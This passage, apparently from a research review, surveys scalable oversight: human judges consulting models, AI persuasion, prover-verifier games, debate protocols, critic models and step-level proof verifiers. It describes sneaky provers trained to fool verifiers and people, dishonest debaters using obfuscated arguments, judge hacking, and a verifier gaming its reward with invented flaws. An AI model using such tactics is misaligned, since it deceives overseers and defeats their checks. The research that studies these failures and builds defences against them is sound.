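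Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after consulting the model. They would have scored 75% by copying its initial answers. Half of them had read the model's arguments for both options before questioning it. That half scored 73% and the other half 69%. The arguments had no clear overall benefit, but an exploratory analysis found that they helped on the questions the model got wrong.

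In 72 conversations, participants reached the right answer even though the model's initial answer was wrong. In 20 of these, the model simply gave arguments for the right answer later. In 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer by probing it in different ways, or both. So when participants corrected the model, they mostly did it by finding problems in its answers.

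The second study gave people much more time. Each of 106 freelancers judged 48 answers from GPT-4, 75% of them correct, and spent about 20 minutes per question researching online without AI. Half also received a list of things to check, written by GPT-4. Participants scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Ten other people who saw no AI answer and only searched the web also averaged 73%. This group was too small, and its scores too varied, to establish that the explanations were useless, but two of its members did better than all 106 participants in the main study.

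Reading GPT-4's explanations made participants more confident in its wrong answers, and Recchia and colleagues found that participants became more confident still after doing their own research. One participant was persuaded after finding "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Someone who weighs evidence correctly should, on average, become less confident after researching many wrong answers, because some of the searches will uncover the mistake. A single search that finds no contradiction can still justify slightly more confidence. A $15 bonus for each correct answer, offered to the last 39 participants, didn't reverse the pattern. The checklists may have failed because the suggestions of what to check came from GPT-4. Experts thought that only 39% of its suggestions on the questions it got wrong were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

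Bowman and colleagues reported a more encouraging result in 2022: people talking with a model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On the factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly, and accuracy was highest when they sent none. This suggests that people answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. Someone who knows 40% of the answers and accepts a 75%-accurate model's answers to the rest will score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.75 = 85% without assessing a single explanation. On the questions they don't know, which are the ones that matter for oversight, they are no more accurate than the model.

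This reading is plausible but not certain, because harder questions might also lead to longer conversations. It also doesn't explain the results of Bowman and colleagues' other task, which asked about stories that participants had no time to read in full. On that task, conversation length didn't predict accuracy, yet people using a model still did better than the model alone.

Recchia and colleagues also summarise a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were in making decisions rather than creating content. When the AI system was the better of the two, adding a person typically made the result worse. The overall loss did not appear in the 2022–23 studies taken separately. Consultancy may also get worse as the capability gap grows. In experiments by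 Khan and colleagues in 2024, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, which lowered the judges' accuracy because the consultants were defending wrong answers half the time.

### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on how persuasive current models are, covering 18,978 text conversations, mostly about British policy. AI systems shifted people's opinions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a separate experiment with real money, an AI system was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at raising donations.

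Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held an AI system to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across the groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims for 75%. Listeners were bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with how strongly listeners felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

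These people were reporting opinions, not trying to reach correct verdicts, and a careful reviewer would presumably check more. Still, the result suggests that reviewers shouldn't give a detailed explanation credit for its length. An overseer could limit how much the system writes, but that could remove details that would help with checking.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Human-factors researchers use the term over-reliance for following AI advice when it is wrong. Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that the effect of explanations depends on how much effort checking takes. In their experiments, a simulated AI suggested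 the way out of a maze. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve and the explanation was easy to check against it. They helped less when the explanation was hard to follow.

A useful explanation can give a non-expert something easy to check. In one of Recchia and colleagues' questions, the task is to choose which of two Lojban sentences correctly translates "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The sentences differ in one word, and GPT-4's explanation translates *klaku* as "cry" and *krixa* as "scream". Someone who knows no Lojban can look up both words in a dictionary without trusting the model. By contrast, if an explanation says that some testimony falls under an exception to the hearsay rule, a non-lawyer still has to work out whether the exception applies, which is about as hard as the original question.

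Developers can try to train models to give explanations that are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues did this with grade-school maths problems in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024). They call a solution legible if a reader can follow it well enough to spot any errors. They pair a large model, the prover, with a smaller one, the verifier, and aim for two properties. Completeness means the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

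In each round of training, the verifier first learns to predict which solutions are correct, using examples from the current and earlier provers. The prover then trains in two roles. The helpful role earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do. The helpful role therefore supplies justifications, while the sneaky role searches for errors in the verifier's judgment, rather than in the solutions, so that the next round can correct them.

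Over the training rounds, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though the prover had trained only against a small model. But they got worse at judging the sneaky prover's. The procedure retrains the verifier against each new set of tricks but does not train human readers, so it also produces a model that is good at misleading them.

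The prover-verifier game made solutions easier to check but less accurate. It reached about 60% accuracy, compared with about 80% for training only for correct answers, which produced solutions that people found hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) avoid most of it by training two models. The solver is trained only to get the right answer, and the translator rewrites the solution in a form that the verifier can check, without changing the answer. With small models on similar maths problems, the solver was right 57.0% of the time and the translated solutions 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for their version of the original game. They caution that the original game might have done better if the prover had been able to reason before writing its solution.

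A translated solution does not have to describe how the solver reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues accept this because they want readers to be able to verify the solution, and a correct proof allows that however the model found the answer. This only works for answers that a written argument can establish. A model's recommendation about which experiment to run may rest on judgement that can't be proved this way, and a tidy rewrite could make it more convincing without making it easier to check.

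Kim and Lee did not test whether people find the translations easier to check. Both methods use known correct answers to train the verifier, and neither paper tested whether the explanations remain trustworthy when nobody knows the correct answer.

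## Debate between two AI systems

In consultancy, the judge hears only one side. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed adding an equally capable opponent. Both debaters see the question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads all of this and picks a winner, for example by asking which debater made the most useful true statement. The game is zero-sum, so training rewards each debater only for beating the other. One model can improve by playing both sides. After training, it can answer questions without a debate.

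The proposal rests on the claim that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. A debater with a false answer has to defend all its statements against an equally capable opponent, which needs to discredit only one. If the claim holds, training should favour true answers even on questions the judge could not have settled alone. Irving and colleagues treat it as an empirical claim that might hold for some judges and subjects but not others. The rules allow both debaters to give the same answer and compete over who makes the more useful case for it, so neither is forced to lie.

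### How a dispute narrows to one claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the process with a code review. Debater A submits a large patch. Debater B claims that one function in it returns the wrong value for a certain input. A traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. B disputes one step, a call to a library of ready-made code, claiming that the library doesn't behave as A described. A cites the library's documentation, and B replies that the live system runs a different version from the one documented.

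The judge can now look up the version number without reading the patch. If B is right about the version, A's defence fails. If B is wrong, its best objection has failed, which is good evidence for the patch to the extent that B is good at finding faults. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. The best opening move depends on an enormous tree of possible continuations, but a single game between two strong players is evidence about the whole tree, and a novice can count the score at the end.

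One line of argument can represent the whole tree only if the debaters stick to it. A debater that changes its answer midway loses. The judge also has to let the debate run until one side has no reply left, because stopping when the matter seems settled could produce the wrong verdict. For example, a judge choosing between holidays in Alaska and Bali might prefer Bali, rule it out on hearing that a passport won't arrive in time, and then reinstate it on hearing that an express passport service takes two weeks.

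### What a limited judge can decide in theory

Irving and colleagues also used complexity theory to estimate how far debate could expand the range of questions a judge can settle. They replaced the human judge with a program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If one system gives this judge a single piece of evidence, the judge can settle NP questions, those for which every correct "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check. If an opponent then replies, the judge can settle questions of the form "Is there a statement that survives every possible reply?" Further turns extend the range to questions about whether there is a statement for which every reply has an answer that survives every further reply, and so on.

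When the number of turns can also grow polynomially, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The theorem states that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge that reaches the right verdict when both debaters play perfectly. Some of these problems appear to need exponentially many steps, far more than the judge could carry out or even read.

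Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose debater A claims there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are really 172. The rules require A to split the range in half and give a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 173, so at least one is wrong, and B picks a wrong one. A then splits that half the same way.

| Range in dispute | A's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
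| 0 to 1,023 | 173 | 172 |
| 512 to 1,023 | 76 | 75 |
| 768 to 1,023 | 38 | 37 |
| … | … | … |
| 1,003 only | 1 | 0 |

After ten halvings, A has to claim that 1,003 is prime, and the judge finds that it equals 17 × 59. The judge has done ten additions and checked one number. The same procedure would take only about 330 halvings for all the numbers of up to 100 digits. If A had given the true total and true counts throughout, B would have had no wrong count to pick.

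The theorem depends on strong assumptions. To play perfectly, B has to know which half contains the error, so it has to be able to count the primes itself. If B could only guess, it would reach the single error among 1,024 numbers about once in a thousand attempts. The judge also has to rule correctly on the last claim, and nothing guarantees that a person's judgement is as dependable as a primality test.

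Training might not find a winning strategy even if one exists. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) study debaters that have to infer from the judge's verdicts what it accepts. They construct problems that competing debaters can never learn but that cooperating debaters can learn after a limited number of mistakes. They also find that a wrong verdict can lead to many additional mistakes. For any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes only d mistakes when the judge is perfect, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes when the judge errs k times. Training real models also risks judge hacking, which *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes as the default outcome unless developers restrict the debaters.

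Lechner and colleagues also question whether extra computation is the right model of an AI system's advantage. They think the advantage is more likely to come from facts and regularities that the system has learned and people haven't. A debater with that kind of advantage may know that an answer is right but be unable to support it with a chain of small steps.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

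Elizabeth Barnes and Paul Christiano ran debates between people, mostly on physics problems, and kept changing the rules to block dishonest tactics. For example, to prevent a debater from exploiting an ambiguous statement, they designed a form of cross-examination in which the opponent can question a saved copy of the debater about what the statement meant. *Debate update* describes one tactic they couldn't block. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that reaches a false conclusion through a flaw neither side can locate.

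A debater can construct this kind of argument without special knowledge. It picks a smaller claim that is probably true if its answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if its answer is wrong. It argues that this claim supports the answer, then supports the claim in the same way, and so on. After enough rounds, the debater has either reached something true or collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

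Barnes and Christiano give a simplified example using RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a code-breaking challenge. A fast test proves that the number is composite but doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, and is therefore prime. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but can't say which without knowing something about where the factors lie, and finding them is too hard. In this example the judge might notice that one argument relies on an easy test and the other on a very hard search, a clue that was missing from the physics arguments.

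The honest debater can only object that each of the obfuscated argument's many steps has a small chance of being wrong. A dishonest debater can make the same objection to a long, sound argument. Checking a few steps rarely helps the judge distinguish the two, because the obfuscated argument's steps are almost always right as well. The judge will therefore reject sound arguments by accepting the objection or accept false ones by dismissing it. Honest arguments in these debates were also long. Two had reached 20 to 30 statements with much of the argument still unexpanded, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to favour the honest side.

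Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can establish a claim only if the argument for it is small enough for the debaters to check thoroughly, or robust enough to fail only when many steps are wrong. They doubt that many important decisions have such arguments. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer without being able to write out, in a reasonable time, steps that a layperson could verify. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things its safety case still needs.

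### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) addresses the problem by making one debater write out its full argument in steps that a person could judge. Any flaw must then be in one of the written steps. The opponent can point to a wrong step, and the judge examines only that step.

The method is doubly efficient because it saves work for both the honest debater and the judge. The honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays fixed as the argument grows, so a person checking a contract would read the same small number of sentences whether it ran to ten pages or a thousand. This result depends on competition between the debaters. Classic theorems show that a weak verifier can check a single powerful prover,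 but they don't hold when correctness depends on human judgements that the verifier can request but can't analyse mathematically.

The guarantee covers only problems for which the model can produce a complete argument that humans can check. The debaters also have to predict how people would judge each step. In the code example, the programmer would have to supply documentation that answered every plausible criticism in advance. Requiring a complete argument removes much of the original appeal of debate, which was that the two sides would spell out only the part they disagreed about.

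### Making the prover point to the mistake

Prover-estimator debate, described in the 2025 paper with the code review example, still narrows the dispute to one subclaim at a time but changes who has to find the error. The prover breaks its claim into subclaims, and the estimator gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability it thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither debater can find a mistake, the estimator wins, so the prover no longer benefits from making an obfuscated argument.

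Suppose a claim depends on 1,000 subclaims, all of which must be true, and the estimator gives each a 99.9% chance. The prover may be unable to show that any one of these figures is unreasonable. But the small doubts add up, as they do for an overseer checking a long argument step by step, and the claim fails. It should fail if the argument is obfuscated, but a sound argument can fail in the same way. To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument, whose conclusion doesn't change when the probabilities of its subclaims shift slightly. For example, a programmer could supply many overlapping tests, so that the patch probably works even if the estimator doubts each test a little.

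An honest prover with a stable argument made of solvable subclaims can beat any estimator. An honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, even when the argument is unstable, using about as much computation as the prover. The protocol thus risks false alarms to avoid false acceptances. Brown-Cohen and colleagues published a corrected version in July 2026, after three of its present authors found that a faulty definition of stability had invalidated the original main theorem.

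*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) has since strengthened the guarantee. In its protocol, debater A breaks a claim into subclaims, and B can either dispute one or show that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. Suppose a claim is true if most of the 99 published papers on a subject are correct and support it, and A reports that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so A has misreported at least 17. Checking one of the 66 at random would expose a false report about a quarter of the time, and checking ten would expose at least one about 95% of the time. If A instead reports that 50 papers support the claim, one false report could reverse the conclusion. B would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it, but can win instead by showing that the argument is too sensitive to a single error.

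The saving grows when each subclaim needs subclaims of its own. With three such levels, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom, but a single run of the debate has at least a 1-in-64 chance of ending on a false one. Three hundred runs, each ending in one human judgement, would expose the lie about 99% of the time. Honesty is the best strategy on every individual question, whatever the opponent does, whereas the 2025 guarantee held only on average and required an estimator adapted to its particular prover. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better on these problems if it can only ask people for their verdicts. Their protocol still covers only the same class of problems as prover-estimator debate, which excludes long proofs in which every step is indispensable.

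### Experiments with assigned answers

Most experiments depart from the original rules by assigning the correct answer to one debater and a wrong one to the other. The judge's accuracy then shows whether the debater with the correct answer has an advantage. In 2018, Irving and colleagues tested this using a program as the judge, which identified handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time, or 74.4% if the liar didn't have to commit to a particular false digit in advance. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but couldn't misreport them.

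Later studies gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges were right 84% of the time after debates between people and 74% after consultancy with one person. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that consultants caused many of the judges' errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. An opponent who has read the text can show the judge that evidence. With AI debaters, judges were right 78% of the time after debate and 80% after consultancy, a difference that was not significant. Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that debates between stronger models did help weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive raised the judges' accuracy.

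Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used AI judges on a wider range of tasks. Debate beat consultancy. It also beat letting the judge answer alone when the judge lacked the source text, but results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, therefore argue that withholding a text from a judge is a poor way to simulate a lack of ability. A judge who hasn't read a story can understand a passage once someone quotes it, but a judge without the training to follow a chemistry argument gains much less from seeing more of it.

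In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges without hiding a text from them. The questions covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technical developments, such as mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules. By design, about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate in which Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides in three short turns each, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single consultant, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%).

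This is evidence that debate can make people give up false beliefs, but weaker evidence that it leads them to the truth. People in the main debate condition started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing, so a debate that only made them abandon their first answer and guess would also have raised their accuracy. The study collected 507 human judgements across five conditions, and the percentages imply that only about 90 people were in the main debate condition, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Taking a majority vote among several judges gave a larger gain, from 43.1% to 62.5%, while letting people discuss a debate after reading it added nothing.

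AI judges responded less consistently. When Carro and colleagues gave them no prior belief, accuracy rose from 85% to 90% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 85% to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4, though the fall was not statistically significant. All three small open models became less accurate, and Gemma-3-4B dropped from 72% to 48%. The judges that were weakest relative to the debaters therefore gained nothing from hearing both sides. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that some judges did not benefit because they summarised a critic's statements instead of verifying them.

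Jiang and colleagues tested a wider gap in ability between debaters and judges. They took 620 expert-level questions on which two strong models disagreed and one of them was right, and gave them to two weak AI judges that scored between 11% and 26% alone. In the debate condition, each strong model defended its original answer for five turns. The judges were right 49.2% of the time on average, about the same as picking one of the two answers at random. When they instead read arguments that the two models had written without seeing each other's, they scored 57.0%. On questions from Humanity's Last Exam, the hardest of the three sets, debate made the wrong answer more convincing than the right one, and the judges' accuracy was only 33% to 44%.

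Their alternative, disagreement resolution, has the two models work together. In each turn, both models identify the crux, the point on which their disagreement depends, and either keep their own answer or adopt the other's. Judges were right 62.1% of the time. But the models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 such cases. The improvement therefore came mainly from how the two models settled their differences, and the judge contributed very little. Always trusting the stronger model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time. With stronger judges, debate scored about three points higher than disagreement resolution.

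Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are cooperative and reason reliably, and suggest that a dishonest model would undermine both protocols. In debate, though, an honest opponent keeps objecting until the end, so the judge at least knows there is a dispute. In disagreement resolution, an honest model that gives way leaves the judge with a unanimous wrong answer. An overseer worried about honest mistakes might reasonably accept that risk, but one worried about deception has much less reason to.

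These experiments since 2023 mostly used free-form debate, in which the debaters write ordinary prose and the judge weighs the whole exchange. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) examines that format. In the debates that the theorems describe, the judge rules only on the last narrow claim. Someone who can't follow a dispute about a payment system may still be able to look up a version number. The poor results with weak judges are therefore strong evidence against asking them to weigh competing explanations, but weaker evidence against debates whose rules narrow the dispute to something the judge can check. However, Barnes and Christiano used such rules with people, and the obfuscated arguments appeared there too.

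## Critics that search an answer for flaws

Given a question and a proposed answer, a critic writes a critique of the answer but, unlike a debater, doesn't defend another one. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained an early critic to check summaries. In one example, the task was to summarise the setting of a story about a king. The summary described a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. The story calls the king "Minecraft Steve", so a reader can confirm the flaw by checking one line.

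### Training a critic

The simplest training method is imitation. Saunders and colleagues had people write critiques of a model's summaries, then trained a model to write similar ones. The same model also learned to write summaries, to identify flawed summaries, and to rate whether a critique was valid and helpful. These ratings mattered because the model had to write a critique even when a summary was perfect. A critic trained by imitation is unlikely to raise an objection that no person would have written.

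In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a critic with rewards instead. Contractors took code written by ChatGPT, planted subtle bugs in it, and described each bug as if they had found it in a review. To keep the bugs hard to find, the researchers asked the contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one at least once in three attempts. The contractors then compared several critiques of the altered code, recording whether each mentioned the planted bug and whether it invented problems. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the contractors' overall ratings, then used it to train the critic, a version of GPT-4 called CriticGPT.

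Planting a bug gives the contractors something definite to look for in a critique. When they compared critiques of unaltered code, they often disagreed about which was better, and critics trained only on those comparisons performed much worse. But planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own, and CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

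An overseer can treat the critic's output as a list of suggestions. In the summary experiment, each assisted participant saw eight critiques, sorted by the model's helpfulness rating, and could adopt, edit or ignore them. Participants found about 50% more flaws with this help and took only slightly longer. Some of the extra flaws might have been false criticisms that people accepted, so Saunders and colleagues also had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a known flaw. Participants found the known flaw 45% of the time with the critic and 27% without it. The writers considered 71% of the assisted participants' criticisms valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted participants' criticisms.

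The critic raised recall with few additional false criticisms. But people still missed more than half of the deliberate flaws. The task took them about ten minutes at most, and the researchers did not consider it hard.

### Flaws a model detects but does not state

Saunders and colleagues compared a model's ability to generate answers, discriminate between good and bad ones, and critique them by stating what is wrong. To put these abilities on one scale, they measured how much each could improve the model's own output. The model writes two answers to a question, and the generation score is their average quality. The discrimination score is the quality of the answer the model rates as less likely to contain a flaw. For critique, the model criticises both answers, a person judges how serious the valid criticisms are, and the score is the quality of the answer with the less serious criticisms.

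Suppose the answer picked by a model's ratings (discrimination) beats a typical answer from the same model 60% of the time, and the answer picked using its critiques does so 56% of the time. The gap between discrimination and critique is four percentage points, which means the ratings contain information that is missing from the critiques. Saunders and colleagues found a gap in this direction for summaries and logic puzzles, but the opposite for addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap did not shrink as models became more capable.

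If a critic rates an answer as bad without giving a valid reason, the overseer has no stated flaw to check and must either trust the rating or accept an answer that may well be wrong. An overseer who reads only the critiques won't know about the bad rating. Training would then tend to reinforce the flaws that the critic detects but can't explain.

A gap doesn't prove that the model is withholding a specific criticism. Saunders and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to be poor, without having found anything wrong with the summary it is rating. Critics can also find flaws that a yes-or-no rating misses. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to say whether code contained a planted bug. In the 10% of cases where the largest of these models was most confidently wrong, critics still pointed out the bug about 54% of the time.

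### OpenAI's code critics

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. On code with naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When the critic reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave "flawless" answers similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The comparison probably exaggerates the critic's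 benefit, because the 24% figure covers only answers the critic had flagged, and its critiques may have swayed the reviewers.

Both models invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include the real bug, but also a false one. McAleese and colleagues controlled this by generating 28 versions of each critique and choosing the one with the highest value of

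reward-model score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more bugs but also reported more that did not exist. The researchers did not know which bonus size would be best for training. When contractors edited the critic's draft, they caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

An early version of the critic did not significantly help contractors judge the hardest code. The contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a difficult competition problem was correct, and they could not run any code. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing power, since they had sampled many solutions to find each pair but only one critique of each solution.

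### What higher recall costs

The best balance depends on how well the overseer can tell real flaws from invented ones. Suppose a system gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and a critic has two settings. The overseer examines every flagged answer and recognises all the real flaws, but mistakes a quarter of the invented ones for real.

| | Cautious setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 90% |
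| Share of correct answers flagged | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong answers flagged (of 20) | 12 | 18 |
| Correct answers flagged (of 80) | 8 | 32 |
| Flags to examine | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 8 | 2 |
| Correct answers rejected | 2 | 8 |

The overseer makes ten mistakes at either setting, mostly false acceptances at the cautious setting and mostly false alarms at the sensitive one. False acceptances generally do more harm in training, so the sensitive setting looks better for that purpose if the overseer can examine 50 flags instead of 20. An overseer who believed half of the invented flaws would make 12 mistakes at the cautious setting and 18 at the sensitive one.

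Flags also become less reliable as the proposer improves. If only 5 of the 100 answers were wrong, the sensitive setting would flag four or five wrong answers and 38 correct ones. About nine in ten flags would be false, even though the critic had not changed.

### Marking the first wrong step

When a solution consists of separate steps, a checker can report where it goes wrong. *FAPO* (2025) numbers the paragraphs of a maths solution and has the checker give the number of the earliest wrong one, or −1 if there is none. After the first error, it is unclear what counts as correct. If a solution says that 6 × 7 = 48 and then adds 10 to get 58, the addition is right but the result is wrong. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels the whole solution up to a given step rather than the step alone. If the solution up to one step contains an error, so does the solution up to any later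 step.

Training can bias such a checker toward accepting flawed solutions or rejecting correct ones. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) notes that a simple right-or-wrong reward encourages models to call too many solutions correct, because the checker only has to say "correct" when a solution is sound but has to find the exact faulty step when it isn't. The paper instead gives partial credit for recognising that a solution is wrong and more for locating the first error. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes the opposite bias. Most of the proofs its experts annotated were flawed, so a verifier trained on them alone could learn to reject sound proofs. The researchers had models repair some of the flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions, then added the repaired versions as examples of correct work.

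Labels for individual steps are expensive. PRM800K, a widely used dataset from 2023, required about 800,000 human judgements. *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human labellers with the proof assistant Lean. A model writes a proof in ordinary language and pairs each step with a formal version, without seeing whether Lean accepts it. Lean then checks the formal steps in order. If one fails, a second model judges whether the error is in the mathematics or only in the formal code. The researchers keep the proofs that pass and those with mathematical errors, and train a verifier only on the ordinary-language text and the labels. The dataset contains 10,634 proofs and 152,005 labelled steps.

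The reward for labelling the steps of a flawed proof is the share of correct steps labelled correct multiplied by the share of incorrect steps labelled incorrect. If the proof contains both correct and incorrect steps, labelling every step the same way gives a reward of zero. After training with this reward, a small verifier labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, up from 48.2% before. The same model trained on PRM800K reached 60.3%.

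These labels are less exact than Lean's own checks. In an audit of the two most common types of mathematical error, another model judged the step labelled wrong to be sound in 13 of 30 cases for each type. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute this mostly to faulty formal versions of sound steps. Converting ordinary language into formal code causes similar false alarms elsewhere. *LeanSide* (2026) reports that a system for checking students' proofs in Lean rarely passed a bad proof but wrongly found errors in 11 of 56 correct ones.

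Large general-purpose models are now good at finding flaws without special training. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested Claude Fable 5.1 on proofs for problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on sound and flawed proofs, was 85%, compared with 66% for their small verifier. When Claude Fable 5.1 chose among 16 proofs of the same problem, it picked a correct one 35.9% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice, so its greater accuracy helped only slightly in choosing a proof.

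### The right verdict with the wrong flaw

A critic can correctly reject an answer while giving the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) tests for this with five datasets of long solutions in which experts marked or described the errors. Models had to say whether a solution was correct and, in a separate task, name the same error as the expert. The table shows the best score any model achieved on each task. The verdict score is an F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both rejecting correct solutions and accepting flawed ones.

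| Dataset | Material | Usable items | Best verdict score | Expert's error named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial MedQA | Medical questions | 222 | 0.94 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond Plus | Graduate-level science | 382 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Modified TheoremQA | Mathematics | 190 | 0.87 | 87% |
| Python650 | Arguments about whether programs are correct | 1,266 | 0.97 | 77% |
| CELS | Law, surgery and Lojban, marked sentence by sentence | 372 | 0.90–0.94 | 82–87% |

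The models were from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are out of date. The difference between their ability to judge a solution and their ability to name its errors is more informative. GPT-4o judged the science solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at naming the errors. On the medical questions, the best model named the expert's error 80% of the time, while a single clinician did so 34% of the time.

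The hardest test used arguments that reached the right verdict on a program for the wrong reasons. The best model identified what was wrong with these arguments only 40% of the time, and human programmers did so 26% of the time. Low agreement among the programmers suggests that some cases were ambiguous, and another model judged whether two descriptions referred to the same error. Still, the test resembles the task of an overseer who knows that an answer is wrong and has to decide whether the critic has found the reason, and knowing the verdict seems to help surprisingly little with this.

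*Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) sets a similar standard for proof verifiers. A verifier gets credit for catching an error only if it identifies the specific defect that expert referees found, such as a missing condition or a theorem that doesn't apply.

### Checking the critic's objections

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a proof verifier trained with the usual reward could invent flaws and still earn full reward. Experts scored each proof 1 if it was complete, 0.5 if it had minor gaps, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong. The verifier listed the proof's problems and then gave its own score, earning 1 minus the difference between the two scores. If a proof deserves 0 because step 3 is false, a verifier that instead reports an error in step 7, which is sound, and scores the proof 0 earns the full reward.

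Their solution was a second check, which they call meta-verification. Experts rated the verifier's reports according to whether the problems were real and justified the score, and another model learned to predict these ratings. The reward for the verifier became

reward = correct format × closeness of score × rating of the report.

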